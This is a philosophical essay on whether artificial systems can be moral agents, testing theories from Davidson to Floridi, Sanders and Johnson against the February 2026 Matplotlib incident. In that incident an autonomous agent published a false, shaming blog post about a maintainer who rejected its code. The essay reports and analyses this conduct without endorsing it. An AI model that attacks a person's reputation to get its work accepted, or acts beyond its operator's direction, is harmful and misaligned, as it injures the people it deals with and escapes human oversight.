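# Can Artificial Systems Be Moral Agents? Applying Human Ethical Theories to Non-Human Agents

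## What moral agency is, and what ethical theories assume about the agent

Moral agency is the capacity to do right and wrong. On nearly every account, adult human beings have it, and stones and storms do not. Most philosophers deny it to infants and most other animals, although people can wrong an infant or an animal. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether an artificial system, such as a robot or a program, could have it too. The question is difficult partly because the main ethical theories were developed with only human beings in mind, who have desires and intentions and must get along with the people they live among. Anyone applying such a theory to a machine has to work out which of those features the theory depends on, and the theories differ considerably on this.

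In the broadest sense, an agent is a being with the capacity to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry starts with this definition, then gives the narrower standard conception, which ties action to doing things intentionally. It also notes that some beings seem to show genuine agency without being able to act intentionally (a spider at its web might be one). Engineers use the word even more loosely, calling a made system an artificial agent if it senses its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. A robot vacuum cleaner is an agent in this sense, which doesn't imply that it has a mind.

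A moral agent is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and, on most accounts, one that others can hold responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. A healthy adult is both. A newborn is only a patient, because her parents wrong her if they neglect her but she wrongs nobody by crying all night. The definitions also allow for a moral agent that nobody can wrong. Philosophers disagree about what a being needs in order to be a moral agent. On the standard view, it needs reasons of its own and some freedom. Most defenders of this view also require phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like to be that agent. On the functionalist view, the right pattern of behaviour and response is enough.

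To hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as worthy of a response, usually praise or blame, for what they did or failed to do. For example, a person who comes upon a car accident may deserve praise for saving a child from the burning car, or blame for not using her phone to call for help (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). Talbert (2019) writes that such a judgment implies that the person has certain powers and capacities, and that her behaviour arose in the right way from her exercise of them. Theories of responsibility mostly disagree about what those powers are.

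In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two kinds of responsibility, attributability and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility* treat the paper as the watershed in the discussion. An act is attributable to someone when it comes from their own ends and values and so shows something about them. Someone is accountable for an act when others may fairly demand that they answer for it. Causing something is not enough to make it attributable. A sleepwalker who knocks over a lamp causes the damage, but the act shows nothing about what he cares about. Someone may also not be accountable for an act that is attributable to them. If a man raised from birth by a violent sect insults a stranger out of real contempt, the insult is his own, yet people who know his history may hesitate to demand of him what they would demand of a neighbour.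 On theories of accountability, blame responds to a breach of the obligations that members of a moral community have to one another, so it matters whether he was ever in a position to take on those obligations.

*Moral and Criminal Responsibility*, a chapter that builds on Watson's work, distinguishes two senses of *accountability*: answerability, which means having to explain oneself, and liability, which means having to bear the consequences. Parents who pay for a window their toddler broke are liable for it, even though they didn't break it. Answerability is more demanding, because whoever calls a person to answer has to consider her capacities at that moment as well as when she acted, and has to be ready to listen to her reply.

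### When behaviour is an action

Attributability depends on the difference between what a person does and what merely happens through them. Most later work on this difference starts from the explanation in Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this account, the causal theory of action, as possibly the most widely accepted one. Roughly, a person does A intentionally when she wants some end E, believes that doing A is a way to get E, and that desire and belief cause her to do A.

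Davidson's example is a man who flips a light switch. He wants light and believes that the switch will turn it on. Without the desire or the belief, the movement of his finger would need some other explanation, perhaps a twitch. The same movement also alerts a prowler outside, without the man knowing it. This is one action with several true descriptions, and it is intentional when described as turning on the light but not when described as alerting the prowler.

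A desire and belief must also cause the behaviour in the right way for it to be intentional. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his hold would do it. This thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His desire and belief have caused the behaviour they would justify, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers have tried for decades to define the right way, without general agreement.

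More important for machines, the beliefs and desires have to be the agent's own. If a parrot greets visitors with an insult because a previous owner found that funny, the desire that explains the insult is the owner's. A program's output can nearly always be explained in the same way, by what some programmer or user wanted. The hard question is whether it can ever also be explained by something the program itself wants.

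An intention is more than a strong desire. Michael Bratman (1987) argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* that intentions play a distinct role in planning. Someone can rationally want to spend Friday evening at a concert and also want to spend it at home, but she cannot rationally intend to do both. Once she intends to go to the concert, she treats the matter as settled. She buys a ticket, turns down conflicting invitations, and does not reconsider without a new reason. Intention also separates what a person aims at from what she only foresees. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt, but if it turned out to be painless, she would not look for another way to cause the pain.

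### The Matplotlib case

Nearly all of these distinctions apply to an incident from February 2026. It involved Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that volunteers maintain and that has about 130 million downloads a month. Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that he closed a request to change the code from an account named MJ Rathbun, because Matplotlib's policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code. MJ Rathbun was an artificial agent running on OpenClaw, free software then about two weeks old that people used to let a language model (a program that generates text) operate a computer and its online accounts with little supervision.

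The refusal came on Tuesday 10 February, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms from AI, dates the attack to the 11th. The software published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, with Shambaugh's name in the title. The post used his record of contributions to portray him as a hypocrite. It also described him as insecure, afraid of competition and prejudiced against AI, and some of its details were false. Shambaugh published his reply on the 12th. By then the software had posted an apology and was still sending code to other projects.

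Shambaugh added in a second post that he had also refused the code because the maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing up the task than the fix would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they would not have accepted this code from anybody.

It is uncertain how much of the attack was the software's own doing. In his third post (archived in the AI Incident Database), Shambaugh showed that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack appeared 8 hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself. The operator then came forward anonymously in mid-February and, according to The Decoder, called the whole thing a social experiment. Shambaugh's fourth post (also in the database)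 reproduces much of the operator's statement. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set up its own scheduled reminders and blog about its work, and had then sent it messages of five to ten words. By this account, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before it appeared.

The operator also released SOUL.md, the file that set the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", an instruction not to stand down when it is right, and an "only real rule" against being an asshole or leaking private matters. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when the instruction about standing down was added. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the software wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance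 that a person was posing as an AI. The post attacked Shambaugh himself, though he sets out his evidence for each estimate. Nobody can verify the operator's statement, and the operator had an obvious motive to play down their part.

If the most likely version is true, was the post an action by the software? One easy explanation, in terms of belief and desire, is that the agent wanted its code in Matplotlib, believed that shaming the maintainer would help, and published the post for that reason. An equally easy rival explanation is that a model trained on a great deal of human writing received a description of a stubborn character, then a rejection, and generated the sort of text such a character would write. Commenters on Shambaugh's first post divided along the same lines. One saw a conscious mind with feelings, and another insisted that such programs can at most mimic emotions in text.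 The scheduled reminders raise the same difficulty about intention. They organised the software's later steps much as plans do in Bratman's theory, but a timetable on a kitchen wall also organises later steps without having any intentions.

### Where each theory needs a mind

Someone who cannot settle that question may still be able to judge the case, depending on the theory. Utilitarians need the least from the agent. They hold that an act $a$ is right if and only if no alternative $b$ open to the agent would produce more total well-being:

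$$\sum_i u_i(a) \ \ge\ \sum_i u_i(b) \quad \text{for every available } b,$$

where $u_i(a)$ is how well things go for individual $i$ if the agent does $a$. The mental states in this formula belong mainly to those whom the act affects: their pleasures and pains, or their satisfied and frustrated wishes. John Stuart Mill (1861), in *Utilitarianism*, wrote that a man who saves another from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes for payment, and that his motive bears on his worth as a person. Mill did not leave the agent's mind out altogether. In a note to a later edition he allowed that the intention matters to the act, so that a tyrant who pulls his enemy from the sea in order to torture him is not doing the same thing as an ordinary rescuer.

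A utilitarian can therefore assess much of the Matplotlib case without knowing how the software works internally. She would count the maintainers' distress and lost time and the effect on readers (about a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side), and compare these with what would have happened if the software had posted nothing. She would still have to decide whether a program has alternatives "open" to it in the sense that the formula needs. She regards blame as another act with consequences, so she would also want to know whether blaming the software changes what it or anything else does next.

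Kant's test of an act starts in the agent's mind, with the maxim, or principle, on which the person acts. A maxim has roughly the form "in circumstances C, I will do A in order to achieve E". The act is permissible only if the person could at the same time will that everyone act on that maxim. Whether the act has moral worth depends on the motive. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers the fair price because honesty is good for business. He does what duty requires, but his act has no moral worth because he does not do it out of duty.

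We could write MJ Rathbun's maxim as "When a maintainer refuses my code, I will attack his reputation to get it accepted." The maxim fails the test because if everyone did this, people would stop believing such attacks, and they would no longer work. But we could also write a maxim for a mousetrap, so a Kantian has to know whether the software acted *on* a principle or only behaved as if it did. Some of the text involved did look like a principle. In a second post, the software listed lessons from the affair, one of which was to fight back against discrimination, and SOUL.md has lines in the same spirit. A Kantian would have to settle whether a sentence in a file, or in a model's output, can be a principle that somebody holds before applying the test.

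Aristotle, in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, compares virtue with grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by luck or because someone else told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he does so from his own knowledge. To act virtuously, a person must not only know what he is doing but also choose the act for its own sake and act from a firm and settled character, which involves feeling as well as choice. A generous person gives gladly, and someone who gives the same sum reluctantly does not yet have the virtue.

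A virtue ethicist would look for a lasting disposition in MJ Rathbun. The obvious candidate is SOUL.md, but both the operator and the software could rewrite that file, and the operator also switched between models from several companies, so different models read the same text. This makes a settled disposition hard to find. The file might be closer to the prompting in Aristotle's grammar example, where someone else tells the pupil what to write. But people also get much of their character from what others told them, and a few days of activity is a short record for judging anyone's character.

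Contractarians, from Thomas Hobbes in *Leviathan* (1651) to David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), derive moral rules from the terms that self-interested parties would accept in a bargain. Each party has a reason to join only if it does better under the agreement than without it. The agent's mental states matter because they give it interests. A being for which nothing can go better or worse has no self-interested reason to join the agreement or comply with it.

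Open-source projects run on a similar bargain. Maintainers give up time to teach newcomers, newcomers gain skill and a result they can be proud of, and the project gains contributors. Shambaugh thought this effort was wasted on "ephemeral" AI agents. MJ Rathbun may have had no stake in the exchange. The mission stated on its profile was to "bootstrap my existence by creating value through code", but a program can print a statement of interest without having one. If the agent had no interests, a contractarian would have to look for a party behind it. The operator plainly had interests and protected them by staying anonymous.

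### Judging the act and judging the agent

An act can be wrong even if the person who did it deserves no blame, as when a nurse injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle. Conversely, Kant's shopkeeper does the right thing but deserves no particular credit. So we can call MJ Rathbun's post wrong without blaming the software. We can also say only that something bad happened, as we would of a hailstorm. But calling the post a wrong *act* assumes that somebody acted, whether the software or the operator.

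Shambaugh accepted the reply that these agents are only computers playing characters, but called it irrelevant, because when a man breaks into your house, it does not matter whether he is a career felon or is trying out the lifestyle. This seems correct about harm and self-defence, but it does not address blame. Both burglars chose to break in, whereas the reply casts doubt on whether the software chose anything.

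Shambaugh wrote that in theory whoever deployed an agent is responsible for what it does, but that in practice nobody can find out whose computer it runs on. A comment from MJ Rathbun's account disputed that the deployer is responsible. According to the comment, an employer can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, while an operator can do little to an agent except add a note to its instructions. That is wrong, since an operator can switch the agent off. Still, the comment replies to a charge and offers an excuse, which is what people ask for when they call someone to account. Shambaugh found it confused and advised against giving it much weight. He later asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the time of his fourth post the account was no longer active.

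## Definitions of moral agency that need no mind, 2000 to 2004

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett treated questions about what a thing wants as largely about prediction, though they seem to be about what goes on inside it. Whether MJ Rathbun wanted its code in Matplotlib is one such question. In *Intentional Systems* (1971) and later in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its material and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and we expect it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

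Someone playing against a chess computer has little choice but to take the intentional stance. She can't follow the circuits and has probably never seen the program, but she can predict much of what the computer will do by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts what a system does, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. He allowed that we can even say a thermostat believes the room is too cold, though we gain almost nothing by saying so, because we already know how a thermostat works.

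On this view, we should judge the belief-and-desire explanation of the Matplotlib post by how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. If the agent wanted its code in Matplotlib specifically, we would expect it to keep pressing the maintainers. Instead, it apologised and moved on to other projects. We can keep the explanation by ascribing a broader desire, to get code accepted somewhere. But if we have to revise the desire after every new act, the explanation no longer predicts what the agent will do.

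In *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which discusses HAL, the computer that kills in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Dennett argued that a morally responsible system needs not only beliefs and desires but also beliefs and desires about them, and that the chess computer Deep Blue showed little sign of these. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, set a stricter condition on how we explain behaviour. One of his three requirements is that we cannot explain the robot's behaviour without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm. MJ Rathbun doesn't meet this requirement if we can also explain its post as the sort of text that a stubborn character would write.

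### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game. A judge holds written conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine succeeds if the judge can't tell which is which. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted the game in *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000). They hoped to avoid disagreements about ethical standards, since a judge can try to identify the machine without knowing which moral theory is true. In their first version, the conversations are only about morality. If judges can't identify the machine more often than by guessing, the machine counts as a moral agent.

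This version depends on conversation, so the three also considered one based on conduct. The judge reads pairs of descriptions of real, morally significant acts, one by a human and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. But a machine might give itself away by behaving better than people do, so they suggested a comparative test in which the judge says whether one of the two is less moral. The machine passes if judges do not rate it as the less moral one.

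A machine that passed the conversational test would have shown that it can talk about right and wrong as people do, but a confidence trickster can do that too. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that a person may be very good at judging that somebody else's lie was wrong and still lie. They extend the objection to the second version because the judge sees only descriptions of acts. That extension seems mistaken, since the descriptions report what the machine did, and a jury also reaches its verdict on acts it never saw. A better objection is that whoever writes the descriptions decides which acts and circumstances to include.

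Stahl (2004), in *Information, Ethics, and Computers*, doubted that computers of the time could properly handle the conversation in a Moral Turing Test. To apply a moral principle, someone has to pick out the facts that matter from the endless details of a situation. Stahl argued that this requires understanding what those facts mean, which depends on having a body and a place in the world, and that computers process data without this understanding. Language models have since made the test practical, and Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran a modified version in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. A fluent machine would not refute Stahl outright, because he could reply that it had taken its sense of what matters from the people whose writing it was trained on. But his objection would be much harder to test, because the machine's lack of understanding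 would no longer show up as bad answers.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics seen through the lens of a moral Turing test*, are more sympathetic. They point out that we can judge people only by their performance, too. Yet they call passing the test only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. Following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they distinguish reasoning about ethics from making an ethical decision, where self-interest conflicts with what is right. A robot could pass the test with a good representation of free choice, without being free or ever feeling tempted. They also expect that people will always be able to find cases where a given system fails outside the setting its engineers designed it for.

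Another problem with the comparative test is that it measures how good an agent is, so it can't also settle whether something is a moral agent. Suppose a judge compares the attack on Shambaugh with the conduct of an ordinary contributor who grumbles when a maintainer refuses his code and then moves on. The judge would surely rate the software as less moral, so it would fail the test. If failing meant the software was not a moral agent, then behaving badly enough would exempt it from moral judgment, and the same reasoning would exempt a human bully.

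### Floridi and Sanders's definition

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders argue that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call their subject "mind-less morality", and their definition covers evil agents as well as good ones.

Floridi and Sanders's main tool is the level of abstraction, which they took from computer science. They illustrate it with three people talking about what is probably a car. A collector notes that it has had one owner and has an anti-theft device. A mechanic notes the replacement engine and the new paint, and an economist notes the fuel consumption and the price of spare parts. All three are right, but each describes the car by a different set of features. A level of abstraction is such a set, defined as a finite, non-empty set of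 observables, each with a range of possible values. According to Floridi and Sanders, nobody can say whether something is an agent before choosing a level at which to describe it.

If we call anything that acts on its surroundings an agent, an earthquake is one. They therefore add three criteria. In symbols, let $s_t$ be the state of a system at time $t$, let $x_t$ be what comes in from its environment, and let $f_t$ be the rule by which it moves to its next state:

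$$s_{t+1} = f_t(s_t, x_t)$$

- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other, so $x_t$ can make a difference to the state, and the system's output can make a difference to the environment.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without a direct stimulus, so $s_{t+1}$ can differ from $s_t$ even when nothing comes in.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rule itself, so that $f_{t+1}$ differs from $f_t$.

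They work through these criteria with Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie described in 1961 and built out of matchboxes. There is one box for each of about 300 positions, and the coloured beads inside stand for the possible moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a draw or a win, the operator adds beads for the moves Menace made. After a loss, the operator removes one bead for each of those moves, so the losing moves disappear over many games.

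Someone who watches a single game sees that Menace responds to its opponent and that the board alone doesn't determine its moves. Floridi and Sanders count it as interactive and autonomous at this level, but nobody could tell from one game that it learns. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees it improve, so at that level it is also adaptive and therefore an agent. Someone who opens the boxes sees the numbers of beads, which we can call $\theta_t$, and finds that a single fixed rule $F$ governs everything:

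$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) = F(s_t, \theta_t, x_t)$$

At this level, the rule that seemed to change stays fixed and only the number of beads changes, so Menace is not adaptive and therefore not an agent. The same argument applies to any program that learns by a fixed procedure. It would also apply to a human being if fixed physical laws govern the brain and someone could observe all of it.

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if and only if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They call such actions morally qualifiable. They imagine two carers in a hospital, H and W, who monitor a patient, make decisions and revise their methods based on what has worked before. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that a reader who can't tell which is which should call both moral agents or else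 say what the description has left out.

They treat whether an agent is good as a separate question. To answer it, they choose a function $g$ of the observables and a tolerance $\tau$. An agent is morally good if $g \le \tau$ at all times, and evil if any of its actions pushes $g$ above $\tau$. For an email filter, $g$ might be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. People set the tolerance using their own moral judgment, so the standard still depends on beings with minds, even though the agent may not need one.

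### Accountability without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable for something good or bad if the agent is its source. To be responsible too, and so deserve praise or blame, the agent must have had the right intentional states. Gary Watson's sense of accountability concerns what others may fairly demand of a person. Floridi and Sanders's sense requires much less, so a program can be accountable even if it cannot answer anyone.

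Floridi and Sanders regarded the proposal as a correction to earlier ethics. Since the 1960s, environmental philosophers had greatly enlarged the class of beings that people can wrong, but few had reconsidered who can do wrong. Writers on business ethics did extend agency to companies and governments. Floridi and Sanders objected that this extension was still anthropocentric, because it accepted a company as an agent only if one could reduce it to identifiable human beings. It therefore missed harms that arise from many interacting agents when no single agent is in control. The objection is only partly fair. If a board of directors decides to dump waste in a river, we trace the company's act to the directors because their decision explains it, and doing so need not reflect a prejudice in favour of humans. The objection has more force when nobody can trace the harm to particular people.

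They expect critics to object that the hospital description leaves out something essential. They answer that if the missing element is having goals, we can add goal-directed behaviour to the observables, and both carers will show it.

Another objection is that a machine has no intentions. They answer that nobody can look directly into another agent's mind, so we should rely on what we can observe. They add that a consequentialist would still count human beings as sources of good and evil even if humans were described as zombies, without feelings or knowledge. Yet even Mill, a utilitarian, allowed that the intention matters to what the act is. If H gave a patient a fatal dose of morphine to relieve pain, that would be a different act from giving it to free the bed, even though we may never find out which H intended.

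Floridi and Sanders answer the objection that machines are not free by saying that artificial agents are non-deterministic and could have acted differently had they chosen differently. But they explain that a system often looks non-deterministic only because the level of abstraction used to describe it leaves out whatever determines its behaviour. This kind of freedom may therefore disappear when someone reads the code. By writing "had they chosen differently", they also assume that the system makes choices, which is what the critic denies.

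They take the objection from responsibility most seriously. They concede that it would be ridiculous to blame a piece of software, but argue that people make moral evaluations without blaming anyone. Parents, for example, correct a child who is too young to be responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves a life, although the dog treats the search as a game. Oedipus killed his father despite trying not to, which makes him, in their terms, a moral agent who is not responsible for that act.

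These examples don't establish as much as the argument requires. Oedipus was responsible for plenty of other things, and the child will be responsible one day. Only the dog clearly lacks any capacity for responsibility, and many people who are grateful to it would hesitate to call it a moral agent. The examples show that a being can cause good or harm without deserving praise or blame, but the dispute is over whether we should call every such being a moral agent.

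Floridi and Sanders thought that the wider term was useful in practice. Large teams write software, often from ready-made components, and other people alter it for years afterwards. When it does harm, we may not be able to trace the harm to any individual. If we accept the software as the source, they argue, we can stop looking for a person to blame and deal with the program. The danger is that we stop looking too early. A general agreement to look no further than the software would have benefited the operator of MJ Rathbun, for example. Deborah Johnson became a leading critic of the idea of artificial moral agents and replied to the paper, with Miller, in *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008).

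Dealing with the program means censuring it in one of three ways, in order of severity:

1. People monitor and modify it.
2. They move it to a disconnected part of cyberspace.
3. They delete it without keeping a backup.

Antivirus programs already offer a similar range, from repair to quarantine to deletion. Floridi and Sanders also reviewed the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics and found that nearly all of its 16 guidelines for individual conduct make sense for artificial agents. The exception was improving public understanding of computing, and they were not sure it was reasonable to expect that of human engineers either.

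Shambaugh's request that the operator shut MJ Rathbun down fell between the second and third measures, and he could make it without thinking of the software as a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a program to building higher banks along a river, which does not punish the river. Censuring a machine could amount to punishment only if the machine had a standing to lose.

### Three systems at two levels

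We can test the definition on a wall thermostat, a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections, and the Matplotlib agent. Suppose one observer watches each system for some time and sees only its inputs and outputs. A second observer can also see the code, the stored data and any schedule.

| System | Seen from outside | Seen with code and stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Wall thermostat | Interactive only, so not an agent | Interactive only, so not an agent |
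| Learning spam filter | Interactive, autonomous and adaptive, so an agent | Interactive and autonomous, so not an agent |
| Matplotlib agent | Interactive, autonomous and apparently adaptive, so an agent | Interactive and autonomous, so not an agent |

The thermostat only responds to the temperature. It can cause serious harm, for example if it fails in winter in a frail old man's home. But it is not an agent at either level, so the rule about causing good or evil does not apply to it.

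Suppose the spam filter retrains itself every night on the day's corrections. In the morning, its user, who sees it only from outside, finds that it treats the same kind of message differently, although nothing arrived overnight. At this level of observation, the filter meets all three criteria, and because it can do harm by hiding an important message, it is also a moral agent. The second observer sees a timer, a table of numbers and a fixed procedure for updating them. These play the same part as the beads in Menace, so for this observer the filter is not adaptive.

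Seen from outside, the Matplotlib agent responded to a refusal and was active day and night without anyone visibly prompting it. The evidence that it adapted is weaker, consisting only of the apology and the list of lessons. If we accept this evidence, the agent is a moral agent at this level, since its post could clearly cause harm. The second observer sees SOUL.md, the scheduled reminders and a language model whose parameters normally stay fixed during use. To this observer, any change in conduct looks like a change in stored text, so the agent no longer appears adaptable. If the observer counts only the language model as the system, the reminders come from outside it, and its autonomy is also in doubt.

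Floridi and Sanders don't think this makes the definition arbitrary. They say we can compare levels and prefer one, for instance because it explains more or fits the data better. In their view, the outside level suits modern software because users usually have no access to the code. Their framework also doesn't require treating humans and machines alike. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) used the same levels in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* to highlight differences between the two.

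Choosing a level by its purpose works well in some cases. A maintainer deciding whether to block an account needs to know how it behaves, but not how it works inside. But the definition gives a strange result if we ask whether the software really was a moral agent. The operator published SOUL.md after the attack, which gave outsiders a better view of how the agent worked but can't have changed whether the earlier post was a moral act. Floridi and Sanders could reply that the file only makes another level available, and that the verdict at the outside level stays the same. This is consistent, but someone who wants to know whether to blame the software still has to choose between two opposite verdicts, and the three criteria don't determine which level is the right one for blame.

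### A stricter functionalism

Semler's Oxford doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), keeps the functionalist approach but brings mental states back into the definition. It begins with an imaginary visitor from space who speaks English and gets on with people but has a body nothing like a human's. Semler asks whether our verdict on the visitor should change if scientists found that its brain was made of gummy worms. A functionalist would say no, provided the brain gave the visitor the right capacities. Semler argues that phenomenal consciousness is not one of the required capacities.

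Like Floridi and Sanders, she separates doing wrong from being responsible. In her terms, a deontic moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally wrong, and a responsible moral agent is one to whom we can also properly ascribe responsibility. But she requires much more than they did. Even to act wrongly, a system must be capable of intentional action, which requires mental states. Full moral agency also requires moral understanding and responsiveness to moral reasons.

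Semler concludes that an AI system could meet these conditions in principle but that existing ones do not. She argues that large language models and systems that learn by trial and error from rewards have no mental states on either of two philosophical accounts. On interpretivist accounts, such as Dennett's, a system has mental states if it can be successfully interpreted as having them. On representationalist accounts, it needs internal representations that play the right role. Her thesis dates from January 2025, a year before the Matplotlib affair, so her conclusion about existing systems may need checking against newer ones. Her criteria don't depend on that conclusion.

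She also thinks it is wrong for people to hand a moral decision to a system that isn't a moral agent, even if its answers are reliable, because this replaces an action with mere behaviour. A future machine that met all her conditions would still not fully replace a human being, because without consciousness it could not fill certain roles in the moral community.

If her conclusion holds for MJ Rathbun, the software harmed Shambaugh but did nothing morally wrong, and any wrong was the operator's. Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, the software could be accountable for the post even if the operator was also to blame.

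## The reply that moral agents need desires, intentions and feeling, 2006 to 2021

In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson called it dangerous to regard a computer as an independent moral agent. People who do so, she argued, lose sight of those who built the computer and put it to work. They begin to think that technology develops by its own logic, and they stop trying to influence it. But she also rejected the view that morality concerns only the people who use computers. She thought both sides had wrongly assumed that a computer must be either a moral agent or morally irrelevant. She called computers "moral entities" and held that their design makes a moral difference, but that a computer can't be a moral agent by itself.

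Johnson agreed with Floridi and Sanders that a computer looks different at different levels of abstraction. But she thought that levels that leave out the people who design and use the machine have no bearing on moral agency. This would rule out both observers' views of the thermostat, the spam filter and the Matplotlib agent. Her restriction helps trace a harm back to the people behind it, but using it to decide whether a machine is an agent comes close to assuming the answer. Human acts also take place within social practices, and we still single out one person as the one who acted.

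### Five conditions for an action

Johnson took her conditions from the philosophy of action. She held that behaviour counts as an action, and so is open to moral judgment, only if it meets all five:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, including an "intending to act". Together they give the agent a reason.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
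3. The internal state causes this outward event and directs it rationally at some state of the world.
4. The outward event has an effect beyond the agent.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can harm or help.

In their review of the debate, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) merge the last two into one condition, that the event has a morally important effect.

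Suppose a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a patient's life support. The signal is an outward event, a change inside the computer causes it, and it affects a moral patient. Johnson thought that computers can meet all of these requirements. She argued that a computer's states can be "internal" in the relevant sense even though they are all physical. Brain states are physical too, she said, so being physical can't be what separates machines from people.

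In her view, computers don't meet the requirement about beliefs, desires and intending. She argued that calling a computer's states beliefs stretches the word "mental", and that stretching a word can't make the computer a moral agent. A computer may serve as a model of moral thought, but a model of something is not automatically an instance of it. This is a fair warning, but it proves little, because a word can be extended to new cases and still be literally true of them, as "flying" was extended from animals to aeroplanes.

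Johnson put more weight on the intending to act. In her example, John and Jack have exactly the same beliefs and desires about Mary. Both think that she is about to do something reprehensible, want her to stop and see a gun at hand. John picks up a gun and shoots her, but Jack doesn't. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traced this to his freedom in choosing to shoot. She admitted that such freedom is somewhat mysterious, but thought that morality makes no sense without it.

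Some computer systems are also non-deterministic, so a defender of machine agency might say that they are free too. Two copies of a program could have the same data and goal, and each could consult a random number before acting. One might then send a threatening message while the other doesn't. Johnson would not call this freedom, and she seems right, but she doesn't explain what John has that the copy sending the message lacks. If nothing about John accounts for his choice, it seems as much a matter of luck as the program's action.

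Behdadi and Munthe point out that Johnson has taken a side in the dispute over free will. She assumes that earlier causes can't fully determine a free choice, and that people do make free choices. Compatibilists reject the first assumption because they think a choice can have causes and still be free, as long as the causes work in the right way, for example through the person's own desires and reasoning. A compatibilist could keep Johnson's five conditions and drop the mysterious element. Behdadi and Munthe add that engineers might even build that element into a machine, which is hard to rule out since nobody can say what it is.

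Johnson's conclusion also goes further than her argument supports. She wrote that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's non-determinism resembles ours in the way that matters, but then concluded that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. If we can't know whether the two kinds of non-determinism are alike, we can't rule out that they are. At most, this part of her argument gives us a reason not to call any computer a moral agent yet.

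If the Matplotlib agent wrote its post without direction, the post easily meets four of her conditions. It appeared in public, the software's internal states produced it, and it harmed Shambaugh. The remaining question is whether the software had a reason of its own. The explanation in terms of belief and desire had difficulty with the same question.

### The argument from design

Even a machine with real beliefs and desires would have got them, directly or indirectly, from people, and Johnson thought that this also counts against its being an independent agent. She argued that artefacts have intentionality, the property of being about something or directed at it, but that their designers put it there. For example, the designers of a search engine set it up to turn a user's words into a list of pages, although they don't specify each list in advance. The engine does nothing until a user types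 something, so Johnson saw the result as the joint work of designer, artefact and user.

She tested this with the example of a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The soldiers and designers are far away, none of them meant to kill this child, and the mine explodes without anyone operating it. But she argued that we would misunderstand the event if we treated the mine like a falling rock, because its designers built it to explode under pressure and soldiers chose where to bury it.

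Johnson thought that her conclusion also held for the seemingly harder case of a program that learns. She imagined one that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and infects them with a worm, learning which techniques work best on which machines until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She argued that the program still learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn, and that the ignorance of the designer and the user shows only that they took a risk.

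This is a good account of why designers and users remain answerable, but it does not rule out that the machine is an agent too. If a gang leader trains a boy to steal and sends him out with a list of houses, the leader is responsible for the burglaries, but the boy commits them. To exclude the machine, Johnson must also claim that a purpose that comes from someone else can never become the machine's own.

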